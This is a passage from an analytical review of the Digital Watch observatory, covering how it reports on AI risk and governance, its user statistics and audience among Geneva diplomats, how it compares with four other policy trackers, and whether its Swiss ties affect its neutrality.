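The lead article in the June 2023 monthly is typical. Under the question "What's the hype?", Digital Watch noted "very loud warnings" that AI threatened humanity's survival, and calls from companies for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, wanted an agency to license the training of powerful models. Digital Watch then gave the opposing view that such rules, justified by talk of extinction, would block open-source AI and concentrate power in OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It gave the warnings and this objection one sentence each, and did not examine the reasoning behind either. Most of the article is a solid country-by-country summary of what governments planned to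 do.

The ending is advocacy. The editors hoped that citizens would stay in charge and recommended "bottom-up AI", citing Diplo's own systems as proof that it works. They claimed, without evidence, that its open-source approach could reduce "most safety and security risks" of centralised platforms. This is doubtful as a general claim because, although open models spread power more widely, their makers can't withdraw them if someone finds a dangerous use.

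In early 2025, Digital Watch wrote in its summary of the first quarterly newsletter that AI governance was turning from "distant existential threats" to "today's tangible issues", such as jobs, education and privacy. This mixes a factual claim about what governments were paying attention to with the opinion that existential threats are distant, which experts disagree about.

The warnings continued in September 2025, when Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers joined a call for governments to agree by 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Digital Watch summarised the call fairly, including the concern that people could lose meaningful control of advanced systems. Under the label "Why it matters", the editors then pointed out that such warnings went back to the 1960s and that a new one seemed to appear every week, but they credited this one with a concrete demand and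 a deadline. The tone is a little weary, and a warning's age isn't evidence against it, but the label clearly separates the comment from the news.

In the lead article of the weekly for 22–29 May 2026, the reporting is harder to separate from Kurbalija's own views. The article is about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's letter to the Catholic Church about AI, and according to a note at the end, it is adapted from an analysis by Kurbalija. It reports that the Pope rejects the usual focus on a takeover by superintelligent machines and argues that existential risks may build up gradually and come from the people who own and operate AI. The article calls the letter an "important antidote" to the idea that nobody can stop the AI race. The Pope's emphasis on communities shaping their own technology is very close to Kurbalija's case for bottom-up AI, and a reader would need the original letter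 to tell how much of that emphasis is Kurbalija's.

The short news items in the same issue are much plainer. One reports that Anthropic planned to release its powerful Mythos-class models more widely only after developing stronger safety mechanisms. Another contrasts Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's warning about large-scale job losses with Altman's more optimistic view.

The session reports contain more of the arguments made by people worried about advanced AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, for instance, covers a New Delhi meeting at which officials and safety advocates discussed how governments could coordinate. In May 2024, the topic page's section on safety and security covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks but not the risk of losing control of highly capable systems, and the page's introduction described robots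 ready to take over the world as "purely fixtures of science fiction (at least for now)".

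## Who uses it, and how does it compare with other policy trackers?

Diplo built the observatory for diplomats but measures its success mainly by the number of web users, which has grown very quickly. There is much less evidence about how many of those users are diplomats, and most of it comes from Diplo.

### The intended audience and the measured one

When the observatory launched in 2015, the Internet Society described it as a tool "to empower diplomats and other Internet policy participants". That December, Ambassador Frédéric Riehl of the Swiss communications office said his immediate aim was to help diplomatic missions, particularly those of small and developing countries, take part in Geneva's digital policy discussions (Digital Watch, 2015).

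The site had 262,238 active users in 2022, 451,213 in 2023 and 798,000 in 2024, according to DiploFoundation's report for 2024. The report gives the last increase as 57%, but these figures give 77%. The 57% was probably copied by mistake from the same sentence about Diplo's main website, where it is correct. Diplo's report for 2023 gives that year's growth as both 58% and 90%, but its totals give 72%. It is therefore safer to calculate growth from the totals.

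The number of web users doesn't measure how many delegations use the site. Analytics software usually counts browsers or devices, so a diplomat who reads the site on a phone and an office computer may count twice. The total also includes students, journalists and anyone who clicked on a search result. Diplo worked hard on search engine optimisation in 2023 and credited it with part of the growth.

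The site had 1.1 million views that year, 35% more than in 2022, but average views per user fell from about 3.1 to about 2.4. Many of the new users probably came from a search engine, read one page and left, which is a reasonable way to use a reference site. A small mission following a negotiation for months would use it very differently.

The regular readership is probably much smaller. At the end of 2024 the observatory had about 13,800 followers on X and just over 900 on LinkedIn. Newsletter subscriptions would be a better measure, but Diplo publishes only their growth. The English lists grew by an average of 70% in 2023 and the French one by 50%, which could mean hundreds of new readers or tens of thousands. Diplo publishes a breakdown of its course participants (357 of the 528 in 2023 came from governments), so it could presumably ask subscribers where they work too. There seem to be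 no public user figures for 2025 and no published reader survey.

### Do diplomats use it?

The best evidence of regular contact with diplomats is the Tech Attachés Circle in Geneva. Diplo lists eight briefings for the group in 2023 and eight in 2024. Some were general education on subjects like human genome editing, while others closely followed the diplomatic calendar. In April 2024, Diplo took the group through the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, and in October, after governments had adopted it, they discussed what it meant for Geneva.

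Diplo also reported more than 65 briefings and meetings with missions, governments and other organisations in 2023, including two for the ambassadors leading the Compact negotiations. All these figures come from Diplo, which doesn't say how many people attended the Circle's briefings. A diplomat can also attend a briefing without opening the website.

At the IGF in December 2024, Kurbalija gave an example that does involve the observatory's material. Diplo had put transcripts of leaders' General Assembly speeches into its AI system, and users told the team about a use it hadn't expected. A delegate asks the system which countries' leaders raised a subject, then invites colleagues from those countries for coffee. They find out whether the line in the speech reflected real policy or was just a speechwriter's idea. If it was policy, they can plan a joint initiative.

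Kurbalija said there had been "two examples of that" but didn't name the countries or the initiatives. It is a sensible use of an imperfect tool, since a mistake by the AI would lead only to an awkward conversation for the delegate.

Eugenio Garcia of Brazil's foreign ministry told the same session that the tool was "a public service for the community". As a young diplomat, he had found it annoying to sit in the General Assembly hall taking notes on speeches to send home by the end of the day. He also invited Diplo to teach young Brazilian diplomats.

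This is the only one of these accounts from a diplomat, but Garcia was reacting to a demonstration and didn't mention using the tool at work. Garcia also probably knew Diplo well, because its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 list a Brazilian diplomat named Eugenio Vargas Garcia among its lecturers and guest lecturers.

Early in the session, Teleanu asked how many in the audience had seen Diplo's daily reports from that year's IGF, and counted three. This was a small group at one event, so it doesn't prove much, but even at the conference, evidently not everyone knew about the reports.

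### Four other trackers

When Diplo presented the observatory at the IGF in 2015, someone asked how it related to similar projects. Horejsova replied that each observatory had its own focus, according to Digital Watch's *Diplo-GIP DigitalWatch* (2015). That still describes the trackers well, and they differ most in what they treat as one entry.

*Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* describes the **OECD's** database of more than 1,300 policy initiatives. Its main intended users are "national contact points", the people who represent each country in this work. Both they and OECD analysts submit entries. Each entry shows when someone last updated it and whether the initiative is binding.

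The database has an entry for itself, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025). A contact point added it in July 2025 and an analyst updated it that December, but the overview still reads "To be determined". Dates like these are still very useful, and would have helped readers of Digital Watch's ageing AI overview. The database's main weakness is that governments partly describe their own policies, and an official has little reason to report that a national strategy has stalled.

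**Digital Policy Alert** records changes in law and regulation. Its team works from official sources, checks every entry in two steps and follows each measure from draft to adoption or removal. Its count of over 16,000 changes since 2021 includes guidance and enforcement actions, so the number of laws is much lower. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) explains the categories and the workflow. This documentation makes the data much easier to use in research than Digital Watch's news feed.

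Its coverage is narrower. A presentation by its parent organisation, the St.Gallen Endowment, lists the G20, the EU, Switzerland, six Southeast Asian countries and eight African ones, so most of the small developing states that the Swiss wanted to help are missing.

**UNIDIR**, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, organises its tracking by country. It has separate portals for AI and cybersecurity, with a profile of each of the 193 UN member states. UNIDIR's *AI Policy Portal Factsheet* (2024) describes links to each country's strategies and responsible agencies, and a tool for comparing countries. The information comes from official public sources and voluntary submissions. A diplomat from a small state will find a page on their own country, but it may be short if the government has done little about AI.

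**Global Partners Digital**, a London-based human rights organisation, records policy processes. Its *UN AI Governance* is a guide to the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue for civil society groups. It rates the Dialogue "partly open" because these groups face medium barriers to taking part. The co-chairs' summary has less political weight because governments don't negotiate it. The guide is more useful for deciding whether to attend the Dialogue than Digital Watch's event page, which explained how to register.

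| Tracker | Coverage | Who supplies and checks entries | Downloads | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | Worldwide; over 3,000 updates in 2024 | Diplo's editors and a few outside writers, with AI | Readers may copy pages unaltered for non-commercial use | Swiss Confederation and Canton of Geneva |
| *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | National contact points and OECD analysts | Not stated | Not stated; the OECD and European Commission run it together |
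| Digital Policy Alert | More than 50 jurisdictions | Its own team, in a two-step review | Free and "portable" data | A Swiss non-profit; current donors not stated |
| UNIDIR | 193 states and some international organisations | UNIDIR, from official sources and submissions | Yes for cyber documents; not stated for AI | For cyber, five European governments and Microsoft |
| Global Partners Digital | The two UN AI bodies, in this guide | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

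Digital Watch probably starts from news reports more often than Digital Policy Alert does. In its report for 2023, Diplo said that AI helped find and prepare updates, for example by scanning and summarising news articles. This is a quick way to cover the whole world, but any mistake in an article can end up in the update.

### Which tracker answers which question?

Digital Watch is the best of the five for finding out what was said in Geneva. The others record policies, countries or procedures, and their entries don't summarise what each speaker argued. Digital Watch covers even minor local events. *The Geneva Engage Awards ceremony session* (2026), for example, summarises a prize-giving for online outreach and reports that Nathalie Fontanet, a member of the cantonal government, complained that only 1.84% of links on Geneva-based websites lead to other Geneva-based sites. Digital Watch also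 has reports on most sessions of the Global Dialogue. Anyone quoting a speaker from its reports should check the recording first.

Digital Watch is a poor choice for finding out which countries have binding AI rules, because a reader would have to build the list from thousands of news items.

The OECD's database is the best starting point for this question because it covers more jurisdictions than Digital Policy Alert and labels entries as binding or non-binding. Digital Policy Alert is better for confirming the answer because it shows whether a measure is still a draft and links to the official text. For a G20 or EU country, though, it makes sense to start with Digital Policy Alert. UNIDIR's profiles cover some countries that the other two leave out.

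The reader also has to decide what counts as an AI rule. One country may have a general AI law, while another has only a clause on automated decisions in its privacy law. *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) offers a common set of terms for describing whom each rule regulates and what it requires. Describing rules this way is more informative than counting the countries with "AI laws".

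### Is it neutral?

The Digital Watch Observatory describes itself as "a neutral one-stop shop". The Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP* also calls the platform neutral and says that most global actors recognise it as a place where people can voice different views, but cites none of them. At a presentation in December 2015, participants saw controversial issues as the main challenge to the platform's impartiality.

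Its ties to the Swiss government go beyond funding. In 2023 the vice-president of Diplo's board was Jürg Lauber, then Switzerland's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Diplo's 2024 report lists Bernardino Regazzoni, a former Swiss ambassador, as the board's chair. In that report, Diplo called the GIP "trusted and neutral" and also described it as "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere". Diplo's income in 2024 was about €3.1 million, but the accounts in the report don't show how much came from Switzerland.

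Both descriptions of the GIP could be true, since one of Switzerland's goals is to be a good host. When Russia and the United States argue about a UN working group, Switzerland has less at stake in who wins than in whether they meet in Geneva. Any effect of Swiss support on the coverage is therefore more likely to be favourable treatment of Geneva's institutions and events than unfair treatment of a delegation.

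The coverage in earlier sections fits this pattern fairly well. Digital Watch explained Russia's objections at the UN cybersecurity forum, but its profile of the ITU reads like publicity. The 2027 AI summit will be a harder test because the Geneva Internet Platform is already promoting it and encourages readers to stay "involved every step of the way to Geneva 2027".

Also in Diplo's favour, much of its material comes from public meetings and documents, so readers can check many claims themselves. The observatory's actor profiles cover a broad range of governments, companies and other organisations. Diplo also works with governments that disagree with one another. In 2024 it ran training with support from the US mission in Geneva, taught at the United Arab Emirates' diplomatic academy and held a summer school for students from the Beijing Institute of Technology. It could lose some of these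 partners if it showed an obvious political slant.

The observatory doesn't campaign for particular laws, but Diplo arguably does have an advocacy role. It coordinates CADE, an EU-co-funded project whose work includes advocacy by civil society groups. CADE's own website keeps most of this work separate from the observatory, but the observatory's newsletters include Kurbalija's case for bottom-up AI.

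Diplo's outside contributors may also have become less varied. Diplo had 39 Knowledge Fellows in 2023, including people working in Tanzania, Taiwan, India and Trinidad, and six in 2024. Some of the 39 may already have been inactive.

Swiss funding doesn't make a tracker unreliable. Switzerland also supports UNIDIR's cyber portal, and Digital Policy Alert's Swiss parent calls itself neutral too. But an entry with a date, a legal status and a link to the official text leaves less room for opinion than a news summary or an essay. Global Partners Digital gives opinions throughout its guide, but it tells readers that it wants outcomes "grounded in human rights", so they can take that into account.

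No independent assessment of the observatory seems to be public. Diplo's *Geneva Internet Platform recognised as ‘key organisation’ by the Canton of Geneva* reports praise from the canton, but the canton helps to pay for the observatory. The Swiss foreign ministry commissions outside reviews of other organisations it supports. For example, *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, Switzerland 2024-2027* (Bolger, Chounet-Cambas and Watkins, 2026) covers three foundations that work on peace and security. In a similar review of the GIP, evaluators could ask missions in Geneva whether they read the observatory and trust its coverage of Switzerland.
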